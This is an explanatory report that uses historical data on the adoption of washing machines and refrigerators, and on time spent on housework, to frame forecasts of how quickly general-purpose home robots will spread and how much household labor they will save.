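# Forecasting household robot adoption from the history of domestic appliances

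## What is being forecast, and how adoption and housework are measured

In 1900 almost no American homes had a washing machine, a mechanical refrigerator or a vacuum cleaner. By 1960 most had all three. In 2025 and 2026 companies began offering general-purpose home robots, which have arms, move on legs or wheels, and are meant to do many chores. These robots have almost no sales record, so the older appliances are the closest guide to how fast they might spread and how much housework they might save.

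This report covers two separate forecasts. The first is adoption, meaning the share of homes that will own a general-purpose robot, or regularly use a rented one, by a given year. The second is the change in the hours people spend on housework. The second can't simply be inferred from the first, because a home with more machines does not necessarily have less work.

In economic theory, falling prices can put a machine in every home without reducing the hours spent on housework. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, models a household that uses machines and its own time to produce meals, clean clothes and so on. When machines get cheaper, the household always uses more machinery per hour of its own work. The effect on its hours of housework depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily machines can replace human time in producing the same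 result. If the elasticity is above one, paid work grows relative to housework. If it is exactly one, the balance stays the same, and if it is below one, housework grows relative to paid work. The elasticity is probably low for a machine that does one step of a chore and leaves the rest to a person.

### The vocabulary of adoption

Penetration is the share of households that own a product in a given year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *United States Summary* reports that in 1950 about 5.03 million of the 42.03 million households with a recorded answer owned a television set, a penetration of 12 percent.

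Penetration usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. For example, an invented kitchen gadget might be in 1 percent of homes at the start, 2 percent after five years and 4 percent after ten, then in 20, 50, 66, 70 and 70 percent at the next five-year intervals. Take-off, the point at which slow early sales turn into rapid growth, comes at about year ten. The ceiling, the penetration at which a product levels off, need not be close to 100 percent, and in this example it is 70 percent.

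Forecasters can easily recognize this shape afterwards, but it is hard to use while adoption is still under way. A forecaster at year ten who saw ownership doubling every five years would predict 8 percent at year fifteen, which would be far too low. A forecaster at year twenty who saw ownership rise 30 points in five years would predict 110 percent by year thirty.

Price matters to take-off, but dollar prices are a poor measure of affordability across a century in which wages rose many times over. The time price is a product's price divided by a typical weekly wage, which gives the weeks of work needed to buy it. A $900 machine takes three weeks of work to buy at a wage of $300 a week, and two weeks if the wage rises to $450. Dividing by wages can give a very different result from adjusting for inflation. *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?* (Bailey and Collins,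 2009) cites William Nordhaus's estimates that artificial light became about 14 times cheaper relative to other consumer prices between 1900 and 1940, but 44 times cheaper relative to earnings.

### Why old ownership figures are uncertain

There are few data points for drawing an old appliance's S-curve. The Census Bureau took its first separate housing census in 1940 and repeated it every ten years, according to its *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2009). Its more frequent American Housing Survey began only in 1973. An appliance's take-off can fall entirely between two censuses ten years apart. Censuses at years ten and twenty would show adoption of the hypothetical gadget at 4 percent and then 50 percent, but not when the increase happened.

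Census takers also asked about few appliances. Bailey and Collins assembled county data from the 1940, 1950 and 1960 censuses. Their data cover refrigerators in 1940 and 1950, washing machines only in 1960, and cooking fuel in all three years, but not vacuum cleaners. Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-saving durables, women's labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy*, call historical data on the spread of household durables "generally problematic". For postwar Britain, they had to combine household surveys from the early 1950s, trade figures, and an official spending survey with yearly household records from 1969 onward.

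Even a good survey may not count households. The British survey that Scott and Pavlisa used for 1953 counted "income units". People who shared their income counted together as one unit, while an adult who kept a separate income counted as a unit alone, and many homes contained more than one. Only 6 of the 501 secondary units in the sample owned a washing machine, though some of the others presumably lived in a home that had one.

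Trade estimates fill many of the American gaps, but the trade often reported ownership as a share of homes with electricity. A typical newspaper item from the early 1930s, *Electricity In Your Home*, reported that 45.5 percent of wired homes had vacuum cleaners at the end of 1931. Only 70 percent of homes had wiring, so the share of all homes was about 32 percent. Mistaking the first figure for a share of all homes would overstate ownership by about 43 percent.

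Adoption figures can vary widely depending on which homes are counted. In *Technology as Freedom*, a history of the electrification of the American home, Tobey (1997) gives three figures for washing machines in April 1940: 34 per hundred homes, 42 per hundred electrified homes, and 55 per hundred homes with wiring able to run one. Tobey's measure, which he calls saturation, is the stock of machines per hundred households. It differs from penetration because a home with two machines adds two. One of his figures is 108 radios per hundred electrified homes.

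Bailey and Collins start from an estimate that 61 percent of wired homes had a washing machine in 1940. If 79 percent of homes were wired, as the census figure for electric lighting suggests, then 48 percent of all homes had a washer. If 71 percent were wired, as another estimate suggests, the share was 43 percent. Both results are well above Tobey's 34 percent for the same year. Counting machines rather than owners cannot explain the gap, because including second machines would raise Tobey's figure. The gap probably comes from the underlying trade estimates. Anyone fitting an adoption curve through 1940 therefore has to work with historians' estimates that range from 34 to 48 percent.

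A product's name can also change meaning. Bailey and Collins note in their paper's appendix that the 1960 figure for washing machines includes automatic machines, washer-dryer combinations and powered wringer machines, which left much more of the job to the user than automatic machines did. Robots raise the same problem. A robot vacuum moves around a home by itself, but it has no arms and does only one chore, so a forecast for general-purpose robots should exclude it.

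Many modern charts of appliance adoption draw on Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies*, which runs from 1860 to 2019. It builds on an earlier dataset by the analyst Horace Dediu and combines academic histories, census data, audience research and commercial statistics. For refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers, dryers, freezers and microwaves, it uses Census Bureau data from 1992 to 2011 and, for earlier years, the series in *Engines of Liberation*, a 2005 paper by the economists Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu. The lines for these appliances look smooth on the chart, but their source changes at 1992. The series is useful for seeing the general shape of a curve and dating a take-off to within several years, but small fluctuations may only reflect a change of source.

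### Electricity came first

The three appliances needed electricity, except for some refrigerators that ran on gas or kerosene and some early washing machines without electric motors. Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882 with 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Two decades later, hardly any homes had electricity. *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility* (Vidart, 2024) describes how private companies wired the large cities first, then midsize towns in the 1910s and 1920s.

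| Year | US homes with electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 3% | Bailey and Collins, from Lebergott |
| 1910 | 15% | Vidart, from Lebergott |
| 1920 | 35% | Vidart, from Lebergott |
| 1930 | about 68% | Bailey and Collins, from Lebergott |
| 1940 | 78.7% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| 1950 | 94.0% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| 1960 | virtually all | Vidart |

The figures up to 1930 are estimates by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott. The 1940 census was the first to include a question about lighting. The 1940 figure covers occupied homes, while the 1950 figure covers all dwellings, so the two are not perfectly comparable. Utility records provide only a rough check, because when Bailey and Collins divided each state's residential customers by its number of homes, the result was slightly above 100 percent in about a tenth of cases.

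Electricity adoption followed an S-curve, except that growth slowed sharply in the 1930s. It gained 33 percentage points in the 1920s, 11 in the 1930s, and 15 in the 1940s. Most city homes already had electricity by the 1930s, but fewer than 10 percent of rural homes had it in 1930. The federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration that decade to reach them. In 1950, 22.3 percent of farm dwellings still had no electric light, compared with 1.2 percent of urban dwellings.

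A home with electricity could not necessarily run an appliance. Early wiring often served only fixed lights in the walls or ceiling, and according to the Oregon History Project's *Woman irons in electrified kitchen c 1940*, the big manufacturers did not agree on standard plugs and outlets until 1917. Tobey gives the number of refrigerators per hundred homes and per hundred suitably wired homes. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that only about a third of American homes could have run a refrigerator in April 1929, when nearly three-quarters had some form of electricity.

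Each appliance spread slowly at first partly because some households did not want it or could not afford it, and partly because others had no electricity. Nearly every American home has electricity today, so robots will not face that last obstacle. The share of wired homes that owned an appliance is therefore the fairer comparison in this respect, although the share of all homes is the proper measure of penetration. Robots may have other requirements, such as floors they can cross and rooms they can turn around in, but no census has measured how many homes meet them.

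### What counts as housework

Home production is unpaid work that someone could be paid to do instead. Ramey adopts the economist Margaret Reid's 1934 definition of it as unpaid activities that "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services". Cooking dinner counts because a cook or a restaurant could do it, but eating dinner and sleeping do not. The definition includes cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping, managing the household and caring for family members.

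Researchers have disagreed about whether to count gardening, entertaining children, and caring for relatives who live elsewhere as housework. To link early studies with later ones, Ramey leaves out gardening and playing with children but includes care for people outside the household, which the surveys of 1965 to 1985 had combined with care inside it. She warns that subtle differences in classification could shift her estimates by a couple of hours a week. That margin matters because some of the changes at issue are only a few hours.

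Core housework covers only cooking, cleaning and laundry. Scott and Pavlisa separate these tasks from childcare and shopping, which have some element of leisure, and report that studies of the core tasks find much larger reductions in time. A claim that machines "cut housework" may therefore be true of core housework but not of home production as a whole. Robot makers' promises mostly concern the core tasks, so forecasters have to state which total they mean.

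Shifted work is work that an appliance moves to another person or task instead of removing. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, whom Ramey quotes, argued that technology let the American housewife of 1950 produce alone a standard of health and cleanliness for which her counterpart of 1850 had needed a staff of three or four. Servants work for wages, so their hours don't count as home production. When the servants left and the housewife took over the washing with a machine, total labor could fall while her own unpaid hours stayed the same or rose. A home robot would also shift work if a paid operator steered it remotely through the chores, or if its owner spent the time it saved clearing things out of its path.

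### Diaries and recall

Researchers have measured hours of housework in two main ways. The cheaper way is to ask people how much time they usually spend on housework in a week. The other is to have them keep a time diary, in which they record what they do through the day, typically in intervals of five to fifteen minutes.

When surveys ask people to recall how they spend their time, the answers can add up to more than the 168 hours in a week. Ramey cites several surveys, discussed by the time-use researchers John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, in which people's estimates for all their weekly activities totaled between 187 and 250 hours. Each estimate may sound reasonable alone, but nothing in the method limits the total. In a diary, an extra hour of cleaning has to come out of some other activity, so the total can't exceed the hours available. Ramey also cites cross-validation studies that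 found diaries the most accurate source for housework.

Diaries are hard to interpret when people do two things at once, such as watching television while folding clothes or minding children while cooking, because someone has to decide which activity to count. The early American samples were also unrepresentative. Ramey used thousands of diaries from the 1920s to the 1950s and adjusted them statistically to resemble the national population more closely. Nationally representative time-use surveys began in 1965, when most American homes already had the appliances. Some of the best-known early numbers do not come from diaries. A survey of 60 Pennsylvania families in 1912–14, for instance, relied on housewives' recall, and only 12 of the families also kept records.

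## The washing machine

Electric washing machines date from about 1908. In 1920, according to Econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014), 8 percent of American families had a washing machine and only 1 percent had a mechanical refrigerator. By 1940, more families had refrigerators than washing machines, although the average refrigerator cost more than twice as much as the average washer. The business historian Peter Scott (2020) examines why in *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*. Many families already paid someone else to do their laundry, and the early machines needed a person working at them for most of the wash.

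No single series covers washer ownership over the whole period. For 1960, the table below uses census results for two counties. Verda Baird sent one county's results to an Iowa newspaper, and the Vineyard Gazette published the other's in *Definite Facts on Housing Units, Their Condition, Equipment*. The later figures come from the survey table *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001*, *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024), and the 2016 release *US Census Bureau Daily Feature for October 26*.

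| Year | Share with a washing machine | Homes counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | close to zero | all homes, electric machines only | inferred from the date of invention |
| 1920 | 8% | all families | Econlife |
| 1929 | about 19% | all homes, electric machines only | calculated from Scott |
| 1940 | 34–48% | all homes | Tobey; Bailey and Collins |
| 1947 | 61% | urban families | Scott |
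| 1960 | 86% | Jefferson County, Iowa | calculated from Baird |
| 1960 | 67% | Dukes County, Massachusetts | calculated from Vineyard Gazette |
| 1980 | 74% | all households | *Appliances in U.S. Households* |
| 1990 | 76% | all households | *Appliances in U.S. Households* |
| 2001 | 79% | all households | *Appliances in U.S. Households* |
| 2005 | 82% | all households | Adamopoulou and colleagues |
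| 2011 | over 85% | all households | U.S. Census Bureau |

Some of the machines in the 1920 figure may have run on muscle power or gasoline. Only 35 percent of families had electric lighting that year, so if every washer had been electric, 23 percent of wired homes would have owned one. That is close to Scott's figure of 24 percent for 1925.

Ownership rose by only about 11 percentage points between 1980 and 2011, so the ceiling seems to be between 80 and 90 percent. Since the 1950s, people without the money or space for a washer have been able to use coin-operated laundries.

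### What the early machines left to do

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that 98 percent of households used a 12-cent scrubboard in 1900. Someone carried water to the stove, heated it over wood or coal, rubbed the clothes on the board, rinsed them, wrung them out and hung them up to dry. They then ironed the clothes with heavy flatirons that needed constant reheating. A wash took around fifty gallons of water, and in 1890 only 24 percent of houses had running water.

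Until the 1950s the usual powered machine was the wringer washer. The historian Joy Parr (1997), in *What Makes Washday Less Blue?*, describes how women used one. The user filled the tub with hot water from a hose or bucket and added soap and clothes. A motorized agitator then moved the clothes through the water for about ten minutes. Next she fed each item between two powered rollers, which squeezed out the soapy water, and into a rinse tub. She stirred it with a stick and fed it through the rollers again. After the last rinse she carried everything to the clothesline. She was free to do something else only during the ten minutes of agitation. The rollers were also dangerous, and several women told Parr that they had rescued their children's limbs from them.

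The wringer washer took over the rubbing and squeezing, which were the hardest physical work, but a person still had to stay to do the steps in between. A machine like this can save a lot of effort but not much time. A home robot would have the same weakness if its owner had to stay nearby to untangle a sleeve or approve each step.

### Why the refrigerator overtook the washer

In 1925, 24 percent of homes with electricity had a washer and only 1 percent had a refrigerator. The refrigerator's share then climbed steeply and passed the washer's in 1940, when just over 60 percent of these homes had a washer. The washer's share had grown at a fairly constant rate, without the acceleration of an S-curve. Scott rules out affordability as the explanation for the washer's slower growth, because the washer was cheaper to buy and run than the refrigerator.

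Income data also suggest that price was not the main obstacle to buying a washer. In a federal survey of 1935–36, refrigerator ownership in large Southern cities rose from 16 percent of families earning $750 to $1,000 a year to 68 percent of those earning $5,000 to $7,500. Washer ownership rose much less with income, in the South and elsewhere. If price had been the main obstacle, richer families should have bought washers as readily as refrigerators.

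Many of those richer families no longer did their own washing. Some employed a laundress, but more used a power laundry, a commercial plant that collected dirty clothes, washed them with powered machinery and returned them. For these families, buying a washer meant taking back a chore they had got rid of. Buying a refrigerator didn't change who did the work, because it did much the same job as an icebox.

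Scott cites trade estimates that the power laundries' household turnover rose from $236 million in 1919 to $700 million in 1928, while sales of electric washers rose from $67 million to $108 million. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since a family paid the laundry every week but bought a washer once in many years. The number of homes using each is a fairer comparison. At an average of $80 a year per family, the laundries would have had around nine million customers in 1928, while about 5.7 million homes used electric washers in January 1929.

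The figure of nine million may be much too high. It is based on a 1929 article in *Electrical Merchandising*, an appliance trade magazine. Scott also cites a later history of the laundry industry, which gives the power laundries' 1929 receipts as only $526 million, excluding dry cleaning but including work for businesses. Households provided about 60 percent of the laundries' trade in 1939. If their share was the same in 1929, they spent about $316 million that year, which at $80 each is about four million families. By that estimate, more homes had washers than used laundries, though laundries were still a large competitor.

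The choice between a commercial laundry and a washing machine depended heavily on how a family valued the housewife's time. Dividing washer sales by the number sold gives an average price of about $113 in 1929, or less than a year and a half of laundry bills. But if washing by machine took four hours a week that the housewife had not spent before, she would work 208 hours a year to save $80, or about 38 cents an hour, before paying for the machine, its repairs and its electricity. A family could also send out less laundry in a bad month, whereas if it fell behind on payments for a washer, it could lose both the machine and the money already paid.

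A household that now pays a human cleaner, or one of the new robot cleaning services, would face a similar calculation before buying a robot that needed supervision.

The power laundries also defended their business. They introduced cheaper partial services, such as "damp wash", which returned clothes clean but still wet. They sent out their own door-to-door salesmen and advertised "a three minute washday". In 1925 their trade association began a four-year, $4 million advertising campaign, and it raised the budget to $6 million the next year. Washer salesmen told housewives that laundries ruined clothes, while laundry salesmen warned of crushed fingers and electrocutions. The two trades agreed to truces in 1927 and 1933, but neither lasted. In 1936 the laundries put on window displays of bacteria found in washing machines. The domestic ice industry, by contrast, was slow to organize against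 the refrigerator.

Scott finds further evidence of the laundries' strength in the sales of gasoline-powered washers, which grew much faster than sales of electric ones in the mid-1930s. People who bought gasoline washers lived in rural areas that usually had no laundry nearby. This is suggestive, but sales of gasoline washers may also have grown quickly because they started from a smaller base.

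### Door-to-door selling and the price collapse

During the 1920s salesmen sold most washers in the buyer's home. Scott quotes the sales manager of Easy, a large manufacturer, who said in 1927 that house-to-house selling directly produced 70 to 75 percent of sales. Maytag, the industry leader, supervised about 6,800 door-to-door salesmen that year. Their standard method was to offer a free wash, do all of it in front of the housewife, and only then press her to buy. Maytag expected six demonstrations to lead to three home trials and one sale.

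The trade called this "forced selling". *Electrical Merchandising* explained that a washer gave its owner neither status nor entertainment, and that a family could always put off buying one and send the clothes out. The best prospects were blue-collar housewives who washed by hand. A 1940 trade article estimated that about a quarter of the women who sent their washing out would refuse to do it themselves even if they were given a machine.

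Most buyers paid in instalments. Hurley, another manufacturer, sold 95 percent of its machines this way in the early 1920s, and Maytag sold about 75 percent over the decade. Credit didn't reduce the hours of work the machine required, but it let salesmen compare a weekly payment of about a dollar with a weekly laundry bill of about the same amount, and point out that the payments would end.

This way of selling was expensive. Salesmen usually received 10 to 15 percent of the list price, and the retailer and supervisors also had to be paid. In 1937 an executive at Sears, the mail-order and store chain, said the company could sell its own washer for $89.50 when an equivalent from a leading manufacturer cost $155. Most of the difference came from a smaller retail margin.

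The system broke down during the Depression as manufacturers cut prices. In September 1930 Easy cut the price of one model from $99.50 to $79.50, and other manufacturers matched or undercut it. By January 1933 the cheapest machines cost $30 to $40, though some were stripped-down models meant to draw customers into the store. The average prices below are Scott's figures for sales revenue divided by the number of machines sold.

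| Year | Washers sold | Average price | Power laundry receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 726,000 | $143 | $360 million |
| 1929 | 956,000 | $113 | $526 million |
| 1931 | 812,000 | $85 | $445 million |
| 1933 | 966,700 | $62 | $279 million |
| 1935 | 1,228,800 | $65 | $343 million |
| 1940 | 1,552,700 | $73 | $432 million |
| 1941 | 2,014,400 | $79 | $490 million |

The average price of a washing machine fell by 45 percent between 1929 and 1933. For someone earning a steady $25 a week, that would have cut the price from about four and a half weeks' pay to two and a half. Wages also fell, so the actual drop in weeks' pay was smaller. Unit sales in 1933 were just above their 1929 level, which was a good result in a depression but not rapid growth.

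The buyers had changed as well. Many factory workers could no longer afford a washer, while white-collar families on reduced incomes bought one to stop paying a commercial laundry. These customers compared prices in shops, and the lower margins left little money to pay door-to-door salesmen.

Manufacturers had less room to cut production costs. A 1940 government report found that they bought many of their materials partly or wholly finished, which limited what they could save in their own factories. Companies can reduce selling costs and profits only so far, and the average price rose slowly after 1933. An early cut in a robot's price could also reflect a smaller profit margin rather than a steady fall in manufacturing costs.

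### The South and the large New England cities

Washers sold worst in the South. White families there had long paid Black women to do their laundry, and many white women regarded heavy housework as beneath them, an attitude Scott traces to slavery. Black women had few other ways to earn a living, so their wages were low enough for most blue-collar white families to hire them. Maytag closed its Atlanta branch in 1930, after five years, because of weak demand and high selling costs.

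Some dealers responded with racist sales pitches, telling white housewives that it was unsanitary to let a Black laundress take their clothes home. One dealer in Birmingham, Alabama, reportedly sold 187 washers in one month with this argument. Resistance in the South persisted, however. In 1947, only 36 percent of urban families in the South had a washer, compared with 76 percent in the Midwest, and 48 percent of Southern families used a power laundry, the highest share of any region.

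New England's low ownership had a different cause, since the region had about the average number of domestic workers for its population. Among families there earning $3,000 to $3,500 in 1935–36, 8 percent had a washer in the very largest cities, 37 percent in large cities, 54 percent in medium-sized ones and 64 percent in small ones. Scott thinks the likely reason is lack of space. The rinse tubs beside a washer could triple the room it needed, which was a problem in an apartment without a basement or a large kitchen. But power laundries were also strongest in large cities, so we can't tell from these figures how much was due to lack of space and how much to a good alternative.

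Both regions show that a national average can hide local limits on demand. Home robots could likewise spread slowly, even among families who can afford them, where hired cleaners are cheap or homes are cramped.

### The rural electrification laundry study

Greenwood and colleagues found few controlled studies of how much labor machines saved on particular chores. In the best-known one they report, the federal rural electrification agency supervised a comparison in 1945–46 of laundry done by hand and with electrical equipment. The 12 farm wives who took part wore pedometers to record how far they walked. Detailed results exist for only one of them, a Mrs. Verett.

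| Task | Before electrification | After electrification |
|---|---|---|
| Washing 38 pounds of laundry | about 4 hours | 41 minutes |
| Ironing it | about 4.5 hours | 1.75 hours |
| Distance walked while washing | 3,181 feet | 332 feet |
| Distance walked while ironing | 3,122 feet | 333 feet |

The total time fell from about 8.5 hours to just under 2.5, a saving of 71 percent. The distance Mrs. Verett walked fell from about 1.2 miles to an eighth of a mile.

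These large savings don't measure the effect of a washing machine alone. Greenwood and colleagues mention in a footnote that Mrs. Verett had been using a gas-powered washer before electrification, not a scrubboard. She had no modern plumbing then, but afterwards she had an electric washer, a dryer, an electric iron, piped water and a water heater. Starting with a scrubboard might have increased the savings, while buying only a washer would have reduced them. The results also appeared in *Electrical Merchandising*, whose readers sold the equipment.

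The timings show how quickly the remaining manual steps come to take up most of the time spent on a chore. After electrification, ironing made up 72 percent of Mrs. Verett's laundry time. Even a washer and dryer that needed no attention could have saved her only another 41 minutes.

### From a load to a week

The time a household spends on laundry each week is the time per load multiplied by the number of loads. If Mrs. Verett did one 38-pound load a week both before and after electrification, she would have saved about six hours a week. If easier washing had led her to do three and a half of these loads a week, she would have spent as long on laundry as before.

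As laundry became easier, families bought more clothes and washed them more often, according to the Oregon History Project. The extra washing doesn't seem to have used up all the time saved, however. *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, an NBER summary of Ramey's research, reports that housewives in the 1960s spent less time on the care of clothing than farm and town housewives had in the 1920s, though this comparison doesn't cover their total hours of housework.

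The time saved each week also depends on what the machine replaced. A woman who gave up a scrubboard saved hours, but one who had sent all her washing to a commercial laundry now had to do it herself.

### The automatic washer and the dryer

In 1935 two inventors developed a washer that could complete the whole cycle unattended. Established washing machine companies showed little interest, so the inventors turned to Bendix, an aviation company, which introduced the machine in 1937. Maytag did not sell an automatic until 1949. Parr reports that in the United States automatics overtook wringer machines in 1951 and made up 75 percent of sales by 1959.

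With an automatic washer, the user no longer had to stand by and could do something else during the cycle. Scott argues that this was the breakthrough the washer had needed, and that it triggered take-off in the 1950s.

The ownership figures support only part of that argument, because partial automation was enough to put a washer in most homes. In 1947, four years before automatics led in sales, 61 percent of urban families already had a washer. Canada is an even clearer case. In 1960, 73.9 percent of Canadian homes had an electric wringer machine and only 12.1 percent had an automatic.

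These facts are consistent if we separate families who washed their own clothes from those who paid a laundry. Parr notes that in most Canadian homes the wringer machine had replaced a washboard, and that its users thought it a real improvement. For a family that already paid a laundry, it meant more work. A machine that does half a chore can therefore sell widely to people who do the whole chore themselves, but it will be hard to sell to people who already pay a service to do it.

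Canada also shows that the share of homes that own an appliance may be a poor guide to the work involved in using it. Between 1960 and 1968 the share of homes with automatic washing machines rose from 12.1 to 32 percent, while the share with wringer machines fell from 73.9 to 51.6 percent. The combined share barely changed, slipping from 86 to about 84 percent, although a fifth of homes had moved to a machine that needed far less attention.

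The change was slow partly because a washer depended on the rest of the house and competed with other purchases. One woman Parr interviewed spent the 1950s in remote northern villages, melting ice on a wood stove for the wash. In 1955 she pinned up a magazine picture of a Bendix washer. She moved back to a city in 1959 but did not get an automatic washer until 1973.

Dryers came later than washers. In 1960, about 20 percent of occupied homes in Jefferson County, Iowa, had one, and about 6 percent in Dukes County. Nationally, 47 percent of households had an electric dryer in 1980 and 57 percent in 2001, well below the share with washers in both years. Many families with an automatic washer no longer had to wring their clothes but still hung them on a clothesline. Even in a home with both machines, someone has to sort the clothes, load them, move them to the dryer, fold them and put them away.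 People still do these steps after more than a century of washing machines because the steps require hands.

### Laundry returns to the home

In 1900 there was one servant for every 15 American households, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013), and middle-class women often hired a laundress. EBSCO's *Electric Washing Machine Is Introduced* credits home washers with helping to reduce the demand for laundresses and, later, for commercial laundries. Families also had a reason to buy machines because domestic workers had become scarcer during the First World War.

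The power laundries lasted much longer than the laundresses. Their receipts were 36 percent higher in 1941 than in 1925, and they lost out to home washing only in the 1950s, when automatic washers became affordable. Scott believes privacy was part of the reason, because many families disliked having strangers handle their dirty clothes. Once a machine could do the washing at home with little effort, they no longer had to send it out.

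This is shifted work, and its effect on average hours depends on how much of the chore the machine does. Suppose 60 of 100 families wash by hand for eight hours a week and the other 40 send all their laundry out. The average is 4.8 hours of unpaid work per family. If all 100 buy wringer machines and spend five hours a week on laundry, the average rises to 5 hours, although the 60 families who used to wash by hand each save three. If they all buy automatics instead and spend two and a half hours, the average falls by almost half, but the 40 families who used to send their laundry out each do two and a half hours of new work.

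## The refrigerator

Almost no homes in the United States had a refrigerator in the early 1920s, but about four in ten had one by 1940 and more than nine in ten by 1960. Refrigerators spread fastest in the 1930s, when many families had less money than before. In Britain, where incomes were lower and governments deliberately held back sales, they reached most homes about twenty years later.

### The American curve

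Tobey estimated the number of electric refrigerators in use from yearly sales, allowing for machines that wore out, and checked the result against the 1940 census. The last column below is calculated from his figures for all homes.

| April of | Refrigerators per 100 homes | Per 100 homes with suitable wiring | Average yearly gain, all homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| 1929 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 0.6 |
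| 1933 | 14.0 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| 1940 | 40.2 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| 1950 | 67.1 | 76.1 | 2.7 |
| 1960 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 2.6 |

These estimates suggest that the usual figure of 1 percent for 1920 is much too high. Other sources give higher figures than Tobey's for 1940. Pacific Standard's *The Great Depression and the Rise of the Refrigerator* says ownership of mechanical refrigerators rose from 8 percent of households to 44 percent over the 1930s. Gas refrigerators, which Tobey's table leaves out, may explain why this is higher than his 40 percent. The Henry Ford museum's page *General Electric "Monitor-Top" Refrigerator, circa 1934* gives 56 percent for 1940. If 44 percent of all homes had a refrigerator and 78.7 percent had electricity, then 56 percent of homes with electricity had one, so the museum's figure probably covers only those homes.

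The ceiling on refrigerator adoption is close to 100 percent of households, well above the washing machine's. *Refrigerators*, a food trivia page that credits the Census Bureau, puts ownership at 99.2 percent in 2013.

The yearly gain was largest between 1933 and 1940. The average for the 1940s includes both a wartime halt in production and a rush of buying in 1946–48, so the gains in some postwar years may have been just as large. But Tobey finds that sales relative to the number of homes able to run a refrigerator were higher in 1933–41 than in the 1920s or 1946–64.

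Among homes with suitable wiring, most of the take-off happened in eleven years. Ownership in these homes rose from 14 per hundred in 1929 to 70 in 1940, but only to 76 by 1950. The table implies that the share of homes with suitable wiring rose from 57 to 88 percent in the 1940s, so most of that decade's growth came from homes that had only just become able to run a refrigerator. The ownership figures may exaggerate the speed of adoption, because some families presumably rewired their homes in order to have a refrigerator.

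### What it cost

According to *Refrigerators*, the first electric models sold to American households cost $900 in 1916. Human Progress puts the price of General Electric's "Monitor Top" at $525 in 1927, or 2,100 hours' pay for an entry-level worker earning 25 cents an hour. Someone earning $25 a week would have needed 21 weeks' pay to buy one.

Prices fell quickly after that. In 1929 the refrigerators advertised in newspapers in Riverside, California, cost $268 on average, or nearly 11 weeks' pay at $25 a week. Tobey calculates that the average national price fell by 24.4 percent in 1932 and 12.8 percent in 1933, a combined drop of about a third. In 1940 the average was still above $146, twice the average price of a washing machine and at least 5.8 weeks' pay at $25 a week. These prices come from different sources and cover different models, so they are only a rough guide to the rate of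 decline.

### Why it took off

One explanation is that the refrigerator replaced the icebox without changing household routines. An icebox was an insulated cabinet cooled by a block of ice. The New Hampshire Agricultural Experiment Station's *Electric Household Refrigeration* (1929) describes six cases of switching from ice to electricity. In four, the users kept the same habits, and in three they kept the same cabinet.

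Six cases is a small sample. Also, most American homes had no icebox to replace. Tobey reports that in 1927 only 40 percent of households had any refrigeration, nearly all of it ice, and 17 percent bought ice all year round. Many city households bought fresh food as they needed it. Replacing iceboxes could account for most of the growth up to 1940, when mechanical refrigerators reached about 40 percent of homes, but not for the growth after that.

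The refrigerator may also have sold better to richer families partly because it ran unattended, unlike the wringer washer. The only evidence for this is a comparison between two products that differed in many other ways.

The early refrigerators also needed a lot of servicing. One service company in Jackson, Michigan, made 1,440 calls over six years to the 450 machines it looked after, for problems such as burned-out motors and leaking tanks. An electrical trade association calculated that service could cost as much as $24.39 a year. Dealers for the large manufacturers kept big workshops to prepare new machines for use, and refrigerators weren't good enough to go straight from the factory to the home until the early 1930s. Frequent repairs could slow the adoption of home robots in the same way, even if the robots worked without supervision.

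Neither explanation accounts for the timing. The refrigerator already did the icebox's job and ran unattended in the 1920s, but few people bought one then. Price, reliability and the number of suitable homes all changed later.

There is good evidence that price mattered. Refrigerator ownership rose steeply with income in the federal survey of 1935–36. In Austin, Texas, in 1935, 15 percent of all households had an electric refrigerator, compared with half of families with incomes of $3,000. Greenwood and colleagues note that poorer households tended to buy new appliances later than richer ones, after prices had fallen.

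It is less certain that larger-scale production caused the price cuts. In 1926 there were 95 makes of home refrigerator, many from companies that sold fewer than 25 machines a year. Even Frigidaire, the largest manufacturer, had only 35,000 machines installed in 1925. Tobey argues that prices could fall only when a few large companies made reliable machines in volume, which happened in the early 1930s.

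The dates fit, but prices were falling throughout the economy. Washing machine prices fell even faster, by 19.7 percent in 1931 and 30.6 percent in 1932, although manufacturers could save little money by producing more washers. Yet annual washer sales barely changed between 1929 and 1933, while the number of refrigerators per hundred homes tripled. Price cuts seem to have increased adoption much more for a product that more households already wanted.

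### Credit and government lending

Nearly all households bought their refrigerators on instalment plans. Private lenders offered credit before the government did. The Saturday Evening Post (2017) notes that General Motors, which owned Frigidaire, financed refrigerators as it did cars. Tobey reports that the average repayment period for loans on consumer durables rose from 12 months in 1929 to 22 months in 1938. On a $160 loan, that would cut the monthly payment before interest from about $13 to about $7.

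Tobey credits much of this change, and much of the growth of a mass market in refrigerators, to President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The Federal Housing Administration insured private lenders against losses on home improvement loans. The Electric Home and Farm Authority, founded in December 1933, bought appliance dealers' instalment contracts so customers could borrow on easier terms. At first it worked with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that supplied cheap electricity in the South.

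The direct effect of this lending was small. *The Role of Government Agencies in Consumer Financing* (Coppock, 1940) reports that the Electric Home and Farm Authority financed 85,137 appliances between 1934 and 1938, about 43,000 of which were refrigerators. Tobey's estimates imply that the number of refrigerators in American homes grew by more than seven million between 1933 and 1940. Even if only half of that growth came in the Authority's first four years, the Authority financed little more than 1 percent of the refrigerators added in that time.

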